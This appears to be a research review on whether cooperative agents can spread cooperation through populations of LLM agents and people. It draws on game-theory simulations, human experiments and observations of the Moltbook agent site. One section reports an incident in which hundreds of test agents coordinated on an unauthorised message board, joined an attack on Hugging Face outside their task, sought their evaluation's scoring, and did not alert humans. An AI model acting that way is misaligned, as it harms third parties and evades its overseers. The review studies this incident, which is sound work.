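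The attitude that wins can also be a misleading guide to how well the agents do. With an aggressive majority and no mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 12% of runs with the direct prompt and in 59% after self-criticism. But self-criticism had also made those strategies much less aggressive. They averaged a payoff of 2.43 a round against each other, while the direct-prompt strategies averaged 1.00, which means constant defection. If neutral populations cooperate nearly fully, the final populations average roughly 2.7 a round in both cases, despite the large difference in takeovers.

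Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company behind a model best predicted the outcome. The evidence is mixed, since the two Google models differed a lot. With the direct prompt and a balanced start, aggression won 2% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each company's model also converted its own strategies into code, so some of the differences might come from programming.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed that second problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini convert every strategy, and tested models from four Chinese laboratories. With the direct prompt, a balanced start and no mistakes, aggression took over in 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for GLM-5.1, 2% for Kimi K2.5 and 1% for Qwen3-Max. The average is 5%, the same as for the four models in the earlier study, so the rates varied more between these laboratories than between the two countries.

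A cooperative population was the most common outcome in only six of the twelve Chinese combinations. This isn't good evidence that these models cooperate less, because many results were near-ties between cooperative and neutral. When Zúñiga Bolívar had another model convert about a tenth of the strategies again, the count rose to nine, while the share of aggressive outcomes changed by at most 4 percentage points.

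Mistakes, in which an agent does something other than what it intended, affected the outcome more than which laboratory made the model. With the direct prompt and an aggressive majority, aggression won 19% of Qwen3-Max runs without mistakes and 77% of runs with them. A test without such mistakes could therefore make a population look much safer than it is.

### When 64 agents share one game

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user asked for either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round.

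After playing, each user compared results with one other user and could copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying rose with the difference in payoff, as in Cardillo and Masuda's model. Users also occasionally changed model or attitude at random, so an attitude that had disappeared could come back. The table shows the final share of collective users after 2,000 generations, followed by the population's welfare on a scale where 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% the best:

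| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% collective, 65% welfare | 11% collective, 4% welfare |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% collective, 57% welfare | 9% collective, 23% welfare |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% collective, 91% welfare | 19% collective, 15% welfare |

The population had 512 users in both columns, so the difference comes from how many of them played each game together. In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and split equally among the group. A contributed point returns 0.50 to its contributor in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64, so an agent gains almost twice as much by free-riding in the larger group. An agent in the larger group that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also punishes 62 others.

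Willis and colleagues add that small groups vary more in composition. If half of the users are collective, one in sixteen groups of four will be entirely collective by chance, and its members will do well enough for others to copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64.

This probably explains most of the conflict with the twelve-player studies, where cooperation usually won from a balanced start. Those players met in pairs, so a reciprocator could punish one partner without hurting anyone else. The games and copying rules also differed. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves the question open.

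Willis and colleagues also mixed collective and selfish strategies in fixed proportions, without any copying. In the public goods game, welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. The collective strategies seem to have cooperated only while enough others did. Adding a few such agents to a selfish group may therefore produce little cooperation, even from the added agents.

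### Changing the rules instead of the agents

Copying spreads whatever earns the most, so a designer could try to make cooperation earn more. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of doing this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. Each dilemma had a one-shot version and versions with these additions:

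- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record.
- **A mediator:** players can let a third party choose their move, according to rules announced in advance.
- **A contract:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate get 2 each, while a player who stays out and defects against a lone delegator gets 1. A contract could make anyone who defects on a cooperator pay that cooperator 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other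 player does.

To add selection pressure, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, so that models with higher payoffs became more common. In this table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Rules | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
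| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made outcomes worse in the one-shot games and much better in the games with repetition, mediators or contracts. In the one-shot games, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas. Selection removed that model, and everyone's payoffs fell. When the rules rewarded cooperation, selection favoured the models that used those rules well. In both cases, each model's behaviour stayed the same and only the share of users choosing it changed.

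The researchers have no result for reputation after selection because a player's payoff depends on a whole series of partners, so they couldn't calculate it from separate match-ups. Before selection, reputation did surprisingly poorly. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, whereas Jung and colleagues' models had rewarded good records. Reputation may work only if agents understand the purpose of a good record.

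The results after selection also depend on the population's initial mix of strategies. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation among self-interested players (for reputation, this requires the longer records), but universal defection is also an equilibrium. A population that starts with many more defectors might end up with everyone defecting. Mediators and contracts also need someone to enforce them, and a designer who controls only a few agents can't do that.

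### Tipping a convention

Agents sometimes only need to agree, for instance on which name to use for something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether a committed minority could change such an agreement. In each step of their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents see only their own last few interactions (usually five) and don't know they belong to a larger population.

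Populations of 24 agents settled on one name without any leader. The researchers then added committed agents to populations that had already agreed on one of two names. These agents acted as seeds, always using the other name whatever the rest of the group did. When there were enough of them, all the other agents switched.

The number needed varied enormously. In one population of 48 Llama 3 agents, a committed share of 2% was enough, which is a single agent. Llama 2 needed as much as 67%, or 16 agents out of 24. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents at all. (These models are now several generations old.)

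Much of this variation comes from how attractive each name is to the population, which is hard to predict by testing one agent. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose the names Q and M about equally often. After a round in which it played M and its partner played Q, followed by a round in which it played Q and its partner played M, it chose M 85% of the time. When the names in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulated until the population favoured M. Switching the population from M to Q then took a larger minority than switching it from Q to M.

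A short memory also helps a minority. With these payoffs, an agent that knew what everyone was doing would switch only if more than half of its partners used the new name. Suppose each agent instead uses whichever name it saw most in its last five interactions, and 20% of a large population is committed to the new name. About 6% of ordinary agents will have seen the new name at least three times and will switch. This raises the share using the new name to about 25%, and an ordinary agent's chance of switching to about 10%. The process continues until everyone has switched. Under this simple rule, the critical mass is about 17%.

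The ordinary agents' memories would then contain only the new name, so the committed agents could probably leave without reversing the change. Ashery and colleagues did not test this by removing them, but found that populations usually kept an established convention indefinitely. Llama 3.1's behaviour suggests that a less favoured name might not last.

Critics have suggested that language models in these experiments may reproduce what they have read about earlier experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that populations developed preferences for particular names even when individual agents had none, and that small committed groups overturned established names. The first point is stronger because published naming experiments would give a model no reason to favour M over Q. The wide range of thresholds also suggests that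 the models weren't simply copying a published result.

### Why a dilemma is harder to tip

Each agent that adopts a new convention makes it more attractive to the others, and once most have switched, none gains by switching back. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, however, each new cooperator makes defecting more profitable. A committed minority can persuade some agents to try cooperating, but any agent that acts to increase its own payoff will go back to defecting.

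Repetition narrows this difference because reciprocators do well when they meet each other. Four reciprocators were enough to make the outcome even in the run with eight aggressors. But this effect required two-player games in which agents could respond to their partner's earlier moves, and mistakes weakened it. The thresholds for conventions are therefore a poor guide to how many cooperative agents a designer needs in a social dilemma.

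A minority can also tip a convention in a harmful direction. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents needed ranges from a few percent to a majority, depending on the model, the current convention and the proposed replacement. These thresholds stabilise as populations grow, so size alone doesn't protect a convention. The process doesn't favour beneficial changes, just as a defecting seed could influence its team about as strongly as a cooperative one. Anyone relying on a convention to keep agents cooperative would need to know how easily other people's agents could overturn it.

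## Experiments that place cooperators in human groups

People also adapt to their partners, and experiments with people fill some gaps in the language-model studies. Most of these experiments count only the ordinary participants' choices, so the added cooperators' own choices can't inflate the result. One experiment followed the same people for twenty days.

### Tipping a convention among people

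In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues had 194 people play a naming game in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Ashery and colleagues later gave a similar game to language models. Players gained $0.10 for choosing the same name as their partner and lost $0.10 otherwise. Once a group had settled on a name, a committed minority used a different one until the end of the game. The other players couldn't tell who belonged to this minority.

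By the final round, an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name in the five groups where the committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, compared with 72% to 100% in the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%. These figures leave out the committed players, so they measure only spillover. One of the successful minorities was only one person larger than its unsuccessful counterpart.

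Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, as in the earlier estimate of 17% for agents that remember five interactions, players use the name they have seen most often. The model predicted about 80% of people's choices when it assumed that they remembered roughly 12 interactions, which gives a critical mass of 24%. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the critical mass rises to about 40% with a memory of 100 interactions. An AI agent that gives equal weight to every interaction in a long record could therefore be much harder to switch to a new convention than a person.

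### Contributors who give whatever others do

A minority should find it harder to change a group's behaviour in a social dilemma than to change a convention. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested the effect of placing cooperators in a social dilemma with 24 players, each linked to five neighbours in a network. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point paid 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 points while the group received 2.4 in total.

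In 30 of the experiments, four of the players were programs that always gave all 10 points or always gave nothing. Suri and Watts did not tell participants about the programs, and almost every person had exactly one as a neighbour. The twenty people gave more than people in all-human groups when the programs gave all 10 points, and less when the programs gave nothing.

Suri and Watts report that the return on the generous programs ranged from 0.80 to 1.38 across five network layouts. This appears to be the number of extra points the people gave for each extra point the programs gave. If so, about half (44% to 58%) of the rise in total contributions was spillover. Each of the twenty people would then have given, on average, only 0.16 to 0.28 points more for every extra point from the program next to them.

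In another 20 experiments, Suri and Watts placed the four generous programs in two adjacent pairs. People next to two programs gave more than people next to none, but less than people next to one, perhaps because so much generosity tempted them to free-ride. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given when there were no programs.

This is weaker evidence against contagion than it looks. If people match about a fifth of a neighbour's increase, someone two steps from the seed would match only about 4% of the seed's increase for each path between them. Twenty experiments could easily miss such a small effect. But an effect that small wouldn't help a designer much either, so Suri and Watts' advice to spread seeds widely still seems right.

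Fowler and Christakis had earlier claimed that cooperation spreads up to three steps, and *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* describes this kind of evidence as demonstrating contagion. Suri and Watts think that Fowler and Christakis mean something different by a step than they do. Fowler and Christakis used data from groups whose members changed every round, so some of the steps were between a person's own past and present behaviour. High contributions can persist in this way without spreading along a chain of people.

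### Letting people leave defectors

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) gave some of their programs influence over who interacted with whom. They recruited 1,024 people for 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could either pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour $0.10 or do nothing. After each round, a few randomly chosen players could add or drop a neighbour.

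In most conditions, each person also had one program as a neighbour. Some of these programs only cooperated or played tit for tat, and neither kind stopped cooperation from declining. Others always cooperated and also offered their neighbour an extra chance to change partners. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated, leaving out the programs:

| What the programs offered | First round | Last round |
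|---|---|---|
| No programs in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A random change of partner | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The payoffs suggest that tit for tat failed here because it returned too little to people who cooperated. A person started with 5.4 neighbours on average, so cooperating cost $0.27, while each tit-for-tat neighbour gave back only $0.10 in the next round. A person would have needed at least three such neighbours to profit from cooperating.

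Dropping a defector, by contrast, affects only that defector and saves the cooperator money in every later round. Introducing people to cooperators had the opposite effect because it gave defectors more people to exploit. The extra chances to change partners also helped on their own, since random offers prevented the 29-point decline seen in groups without programs. Offering to drop defectors added about 18 points to that.

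In a further experiment, each group had just one program, with five neighbours. It replaced defecting neighbours with cooperators, helped its neighbours cut ties with defectors, and introduced them to other cooperators only when all their current neighbours were cooperating. Cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without a program. Later in the game, the program moved to the edge of the network while the people kept cooperating, which suggests that they no longer depended on it much. Shirado and Christakis did not test this by removing the program.

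A designer could copy this method only where agents can choose their partners and a seed can offer them new choices. Offering those choices takes more power than an ordinary group member has, but much less than controlling everyone's training.

### Generous and extortionate programs

In a two-player game, a program can respond to one person without affecting anyone else. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four zero-determinant strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Students would have earned the most against any of the four strategies by cooperating in every round.

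The students cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortionate ones. With the generous programs, their cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, but this change was not statistically significant. The extortionate programs beat every student they faced, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

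Hilbe and colleagues suggest that the students refused to cooperate fully with extortioners because they cared about fairness. Over half of the students said equality had affected their decisions. Cooperating 10 percentage points less with a strongly extortionate program reduced the student's earnings by about €0.011 a round and the program's by €0.029.

Simple reciprocity could explain most of the gap too. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. A player who followed those two rates against every program would cooperate about 63% of the time with the generous programs and 37% with the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a reciprocator repeatedly had to cooperate first. The generous ones opened by cooperating and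 sometimes cooperated after the student had defected. Concern for fairness may still be why the students reciprocated, but this suggests that AI agents could respond similarly without it.

People who extort don't necessarily stop when their partners resist. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* is a follow-up with human extortioners. Extortioners earned less from the game than generous players, but a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner made extortion profitable. Their partners kept defecting even though it lowered their own earnings, and the extortioners still did not become more cooperative.

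### Twenty days of prisoner's dilemmas

None of these experiments lasted much more than an hour. But for *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues brought the same people back on twenty consecutive weekdays, and 94 of the 113 participants completed the study. They played up to 400 matches of ten rounds each, with a new anonymous partner for every match. The payoffs were 7 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone.

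For about the first week, people defected earlier and earlier in their matches, and then this drift stopped. One participant described starting out cooperative, feeling cheated in the final rounds, and then defecting in the tenth round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth. In at least 80% of their matches over the remaining two weeks, 36 of the 94 players still cooperated until their partner defected. These players, whom Mao and colleagues call *resilient cooperators*, earned less than the others on every day after the first.

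These 36 resilient cooperators were ordinary participants and all the players were human, so the experiment shows what cooperators do in a population but not what happens when a designer adds them. To estimate their effect on the other players, Mao and colleagues simulated a population of resilient cooperators and selfish learners. Without resilient cooperators, the learners eventually defected from the first round of a match. When resilient cooperators made up 40% of the population, the learners typically cooperated for about the first seven rounds, as the real players had, and this pattern lasted for 4,000 simulated matches. The critical mass of resilient cooperators was about 10% of the population.

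A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose some of the population are resilient cooperators and everyone else defects in every round. A selfish player who cooperates until the last round, unless its partner defects first, earns 9 × 5 + 7 = 52 against a resilient cooperator and 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 against a defector. A player who always defects earns 34 against a resilient cooperator and 30 against a defector. The first player therefore earns 18 more than the second against a resilient cooperator and 2 less against a defector, so it does better on average once resilient cooperators make up over 10% of the population. Longer matches would lower this threshold, as in the earlier models of tit for tat.

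### Why some gains last and others fade

The lasting gains came in settings where cooperating made people better off. In Mao and colleagues' matches, a selfish player who defected too early against a resilient cooperator lost future payoffs. When Shirado and Christakis' programs helped people drop defectors, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors. Suri and Watts' generous programs gave the same amount whatever their neighbours did, so a neighbour who gave more always earned less. People still gave a little more, but not enough to set off further increases.

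The length of the experiment also matters. If Mao and colleagues had stopped after a few days, they would have seen cooperation eroding and might have expected it to disappear. They would also have overestimated the number of resilient cooperators, because some people who began that way gave up later.

Another difference could come from what people can see of each other's choices. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one program in groups that played ten rounds of a public goods game. The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Unlike Suri and Watts' players, participants saw only the group's total contribution. The program's strategy made little difference to what people gave, or to whether they cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards. A cooperative agent may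 therefore need others to see what it gives in order to influence them. But the final sample of 236 people provides only about 13 groups for each combination of the program's strategy and label, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

### When people know that a player is a program

Mutzner and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people treat a program differently when they think it is a program. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, and they found no sign that it affected how people played the prisoner's dilemma afterwards. About a fifth of participants doubted what they had heard about their group, but leaving them out did not change the main findings.

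This differs from what usually happens in pairs. Mutzner and colleagues report that earlier research consistently found a "machine penalty", meaning that people cooperate less with AI partners than with human ones. One explanation is that people exploit machines because they expect them to be less sensitive to social cues and sanctions. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* also cites a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated less when told that their partner was an agent. When players see only the group's total, they can't single out the machine, so they have less chance to exploit it.

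Participants in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less than people to preventing a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and prevented the loss more often when people let an agent play for them, but the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents.

Shirado and Christakis' method still worked in eight further groups where people knew which neighbours were programs and which offers to drop defectors came from them. Leaving a defector saves a person money no matter who suggests it. A seed that depends on goodwill is probably more vulnerable to the machine penalty than one that gives people a useful option.

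### Language-model agents in human groups

Language models can also try to talk people into cooperating. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people for five-round games in groups of up to five. In each round, players had 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player to prevent a flood. If the group fell short, everyone had an 80% chance of losing the tokens they had kept. Some players chose a contribution, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then change their contribution.

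Assistants that argued for cooperation raised contributions and how often groups met the target, especially when they tailored their arguments to the player. The effect faded after the first few rounds, although the chats continued. Assistants that argued for selfishness had a larger and much longer-lasting effect. The fading is somewhat surprising because this game resembles a stag hunt. If everyone else gives 6, a player who also gives 6 keeps 4 tokens, while one who gives nothing keeps 2 on average.

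Every player in a treated group had an assistant, which gave advice but was not a member of the group. The study therefore measures direct persuasion and can't show whether people who became more cooperative influenced others who had not spoken to an assistant. The asymmetry in influence it found would make competing seeds a bigger problem than in Hsing and colleagues' teams, where cooperative and defecting seeds had about equal influence.

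*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer to seeding, though its task was not a social dilemma. It varied the proportion of language-model agents in groups that had to agree on how to describe things. A few agents helped people reach a consensus by adapting to human wording. At intermediate proportions, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement became less stable. With many agents, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' wording. People at first resisted wording that seemed AI-generated, then increasingly conformed as it approached the group norm. Adding more agents can therefore make agreement less stable before making it more stable, at least when the agents adapt instead of holding to one position.

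### What may not carry over to AI agents

People forget, and this can help cooperation recover. Mao and colleagues' participants became about 17 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the ninth round, and 14 points more likely in the tenth, between the last match of one day and the first match of the next. An AI agent that keeps its full record may not show this recovery. If its owner clears the record every night, the agent will also lose its information about which partners cooperated.

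People also bring habits from outside the game. Mutzner and colleagues cite the idea that cooperation is often an automatic response learned in daily life, where a person's reputation follows them from one situation to the next. This might explain why people give to anonymous strangers who can't repay them. Paying to punish unfairness, which made extortion less profitable in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, may be another such habit. A language model may imitate these habits because it learned from human writing, but an agent trained only on payoffs would have no reason to, unless its reputation also followed it between tasks.

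People differ from each other more than copies of one model do. Nearly 40% of Mao and colleagues' participants were resilient cooperators without any encouragement, well above the estimated critical mass of 10%. A population of identical agents might have none, in which case the designer would have to add them all.

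## Observations of AI agents in real use

Observations of agents in real use can show that a change happened, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused it. Agents often choose whom to deal with, and researchers usually have no comparable group that wasn't exposed to the influence they are studying. If two agents that often interact behave alike, one may have changed the other, but they may also have sought each other out because they were already alike, or both may have reacted to the same event.

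### Contact without much change on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether its agents change through contact. They converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and then made three comparisons:

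- **Early and late posts.** Among agents with at least ten posts, content usually changed only modestly between the first and second half of their history, and least among the most active agents. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average post as toward it.
- **Popular and unpopular posts.** An agent that learned from votes would write more like its highest-scoring posts and less like its lowest-scoring ones. On average agents did neither, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.
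- **Posts before and after a comment.** After commenting on another agent's post, agents did not on average write more like that post. The results largely matched those for random posts from the same day.

This is good evidence that contact rarely changed what agents wrote about. It is weaker evidence about interaction style, because an agent could become ruder while sticking to its usual subjects. Li and colleagues repeated the second and third comparisons with word sequences, which would catch some changes in tone, and again found almost nothing. But they didn't measure whether agents became more helpful or more hostile.

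The agents also had little contact that could have changed them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the activity of 148,335 agents during the site's first month. Nearly two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of commenting was mutual. Over half of all posts were machine-readable commands for trading a token, and agents published 356,389 of these on a single day. An average over the whole site may therefore miss what happens between agents that talk to each other at length.

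Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents respond strongly to votes. They compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the personas those agents had declared. For 71% of the agents, posts matched the persona less well after the agent's most upvoted post than before it, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Votes may not have caused this fall, because agents' activity was drifting away from their personas over time anyway and the flood of token posts came partway through the month. Feng and colleagues didn't check whether similarity also fell after a randomly chosen post. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by shuffling scores, so their finding of no effect is more convincing.

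People may also cause some of the apparent changes in agents' behaviour. According to Feng and colleagues, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, and found that humans had started many of the site's viral phenomena. If an agent suddenly becomes friendlier, its owner may have rewritten its instructions.

### Hostile threads

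Of the behaviors seen on Moltbook, hostility shows the clearest signs of spreading. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label posts and comments as hostile if they openly attacked another agent. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. After a hostile first comment, 25.9% of comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise.

These differences are large, but a provocative subject could cause both the hostile post and the hostile comments. A few agents that are hostile everywhere could also create the pattern by gathering in the same threads. To show that hostility changes agents, researchers would have to follow the same agent from a hostile thread into its next calm one. Most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies to the others were neutral, so many agents seem to have ignored attacks instead of returning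 them.

Agents objected when others broke a community's conventions. Feng and colleagues examined 886 posts that agents wrote about token commands appearing in communities on other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. The study doesn't show whether the complaints reduced the number of token posts, which a designer hoping to enforce norms through a few agents would need to know.

A designer might also struggle to find influential positions for seed agents on a site like this. Li and colleagues looked for agents that attracted far more attention than others. They found fewer than ten at a time, and these were different agents on different days, so an agent that is well placed now may have little reach a week later.

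### An attack that spread through a message board

Agents at OpenAI influenced each other far more in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had set up without permission, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

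Of the 1,200 agents, 500 did not take part in the attack, but many of these were not active on the board at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. The share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent confirmed an early success.

At most about 50 of those 533 agents stayed out, and some of them may just have been busy with other work. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's systems but otherwise continued. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, including one that gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it."

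An objection could work when an agent made it openly. One agent asked the board whether it should email an outside researcher to ask for access to data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The objector appears to be the agent whose discovery had started the attack, so its standing on the board may have helped. No agent alerted a human, and a scan of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

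The incident shows that messages can change the behavior of hundreds of agents within hours. It is less clear whether they changed the agents' underlying tendencies. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and many had been stuck on impossible tasks, so they may all have been willing to join as soon as they learned an attack was possible. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about how the test would score them, while 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. One researcher also noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases.

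METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, which rules out a useful comparison with agents that had the same impossible tasks but no board. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warns that these agents made errors. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

A shared goal may explain why these agents acted on each other's messages and Moltbook's agents mostly did not. Another agent's discovery could help a reader of the board with a task it was already working on, but a typical Moltbook post gives readers no such reason to change what they do.

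The incident also shows a problem with measuring success by cooperation. In a group like this, a seed that made agents more helpful to each other could make them more dangerous to outsiders. METR noticed no free-riding among the agents, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the rest. One reluctant agent apparently agreed to such an experiment after another urged it to honour its commitment and said the result would save hundreds.

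### Friendly and aggressive bargaining agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which instructions about style seemed to make little difference. In December 2025, copies of Claude bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Some employees asked for a friendly approach and others for hard bargaining. The market ran four times in parallel, and in the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

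Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but this difference was also not statistically significant. The model an agent used mattered more. For the same item, sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 received $2.68 more than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less.

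The trial doesn't rule out an effect of style, however. Judging by the reported p-value, the 95% confidence interval for what aggressive buyers paid runs from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so an aggressive style could have saved buyers as much as the better model did without the trial detecting it. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

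Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports a different result from a tournament between AI negotiators, where warmth was associated with better outcomes. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end in an impasse. An agent learning from these negotiations might copy the aggressive negotiators if it saw only the terms of completed deals, but might not if it also saw the failed negotiations.

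Both results concern how well a bargaining style works for the agent that uses it. They don't show whether an agent treats its next partner worse after meeting an aggressive bargainer, which is how aggression would have to spread through a market.

### What a field test of seeding would have to measure

None of these studies deliberately placed cooperative agents in a deployed population and measured whether the other agents changed. The closest is by Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and gave four of them distinct personalities. A competitive agent called Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for a cooperative one called Explainer and 11 for an agent with default settings. (The count includes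 ordinary words such as "but".)

A designer can evidently place agents with a recognisable style on a live site. But Wilson and colleagues measured only what their own agents wrote, so the study doesn't show whether those agents influenced others. They also prevented the agents from editing their own personality files, because in earlier cases agents that could do so had drifted from their original personalities, and some had become hostile. Agents that can rewrite these files might be easier for a seed agent to influence, whether toward cooperation or aggression.

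Moltbook's structure would suit a randomized experiment. In Feng and colleagues' data, 85.6% of agents took part in only one community, so agents added to one community would rarely affect another. Researchers could add cooperative agents to a random half of the 190 communities with at least 100 posts, and equally active agents with default settings to the other half. Without the default agents, any difference between the two halves might come from the extra activity alone.

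The researchers would then need to follow the same ordinary agents, starting before the seeds arrived. Otherwise a community could look more cooperative just because hostile agents had left. They would also need to record how often each agent encountered a seed, and whether the agent's owner had changed its instructions or model.

Moltbook has its own cryptocurrency for transactions between agents, so researchers could measure actions, such as how often agents keep their side of a trade, as well as tone. If 3.6% of comments are normally hostile, detecting a fall of a quarter, to 2.7%, would take about 6,000 comments in each half of the experiment, assuming that comments are independent. Comments in the same thread aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

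To test persistence, the researchers would have to keep watching the agents long enough after removing the seeds. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) lists the short period after its worst shock as a limit on its conclusions about recovery. It would also help to observe the agents in communities that never had seeds, where they can't read the seeds' old posts. The researchers should also record how the agents treat outsiders, since measures of how they treat each other would have missed the harm in the July incident.
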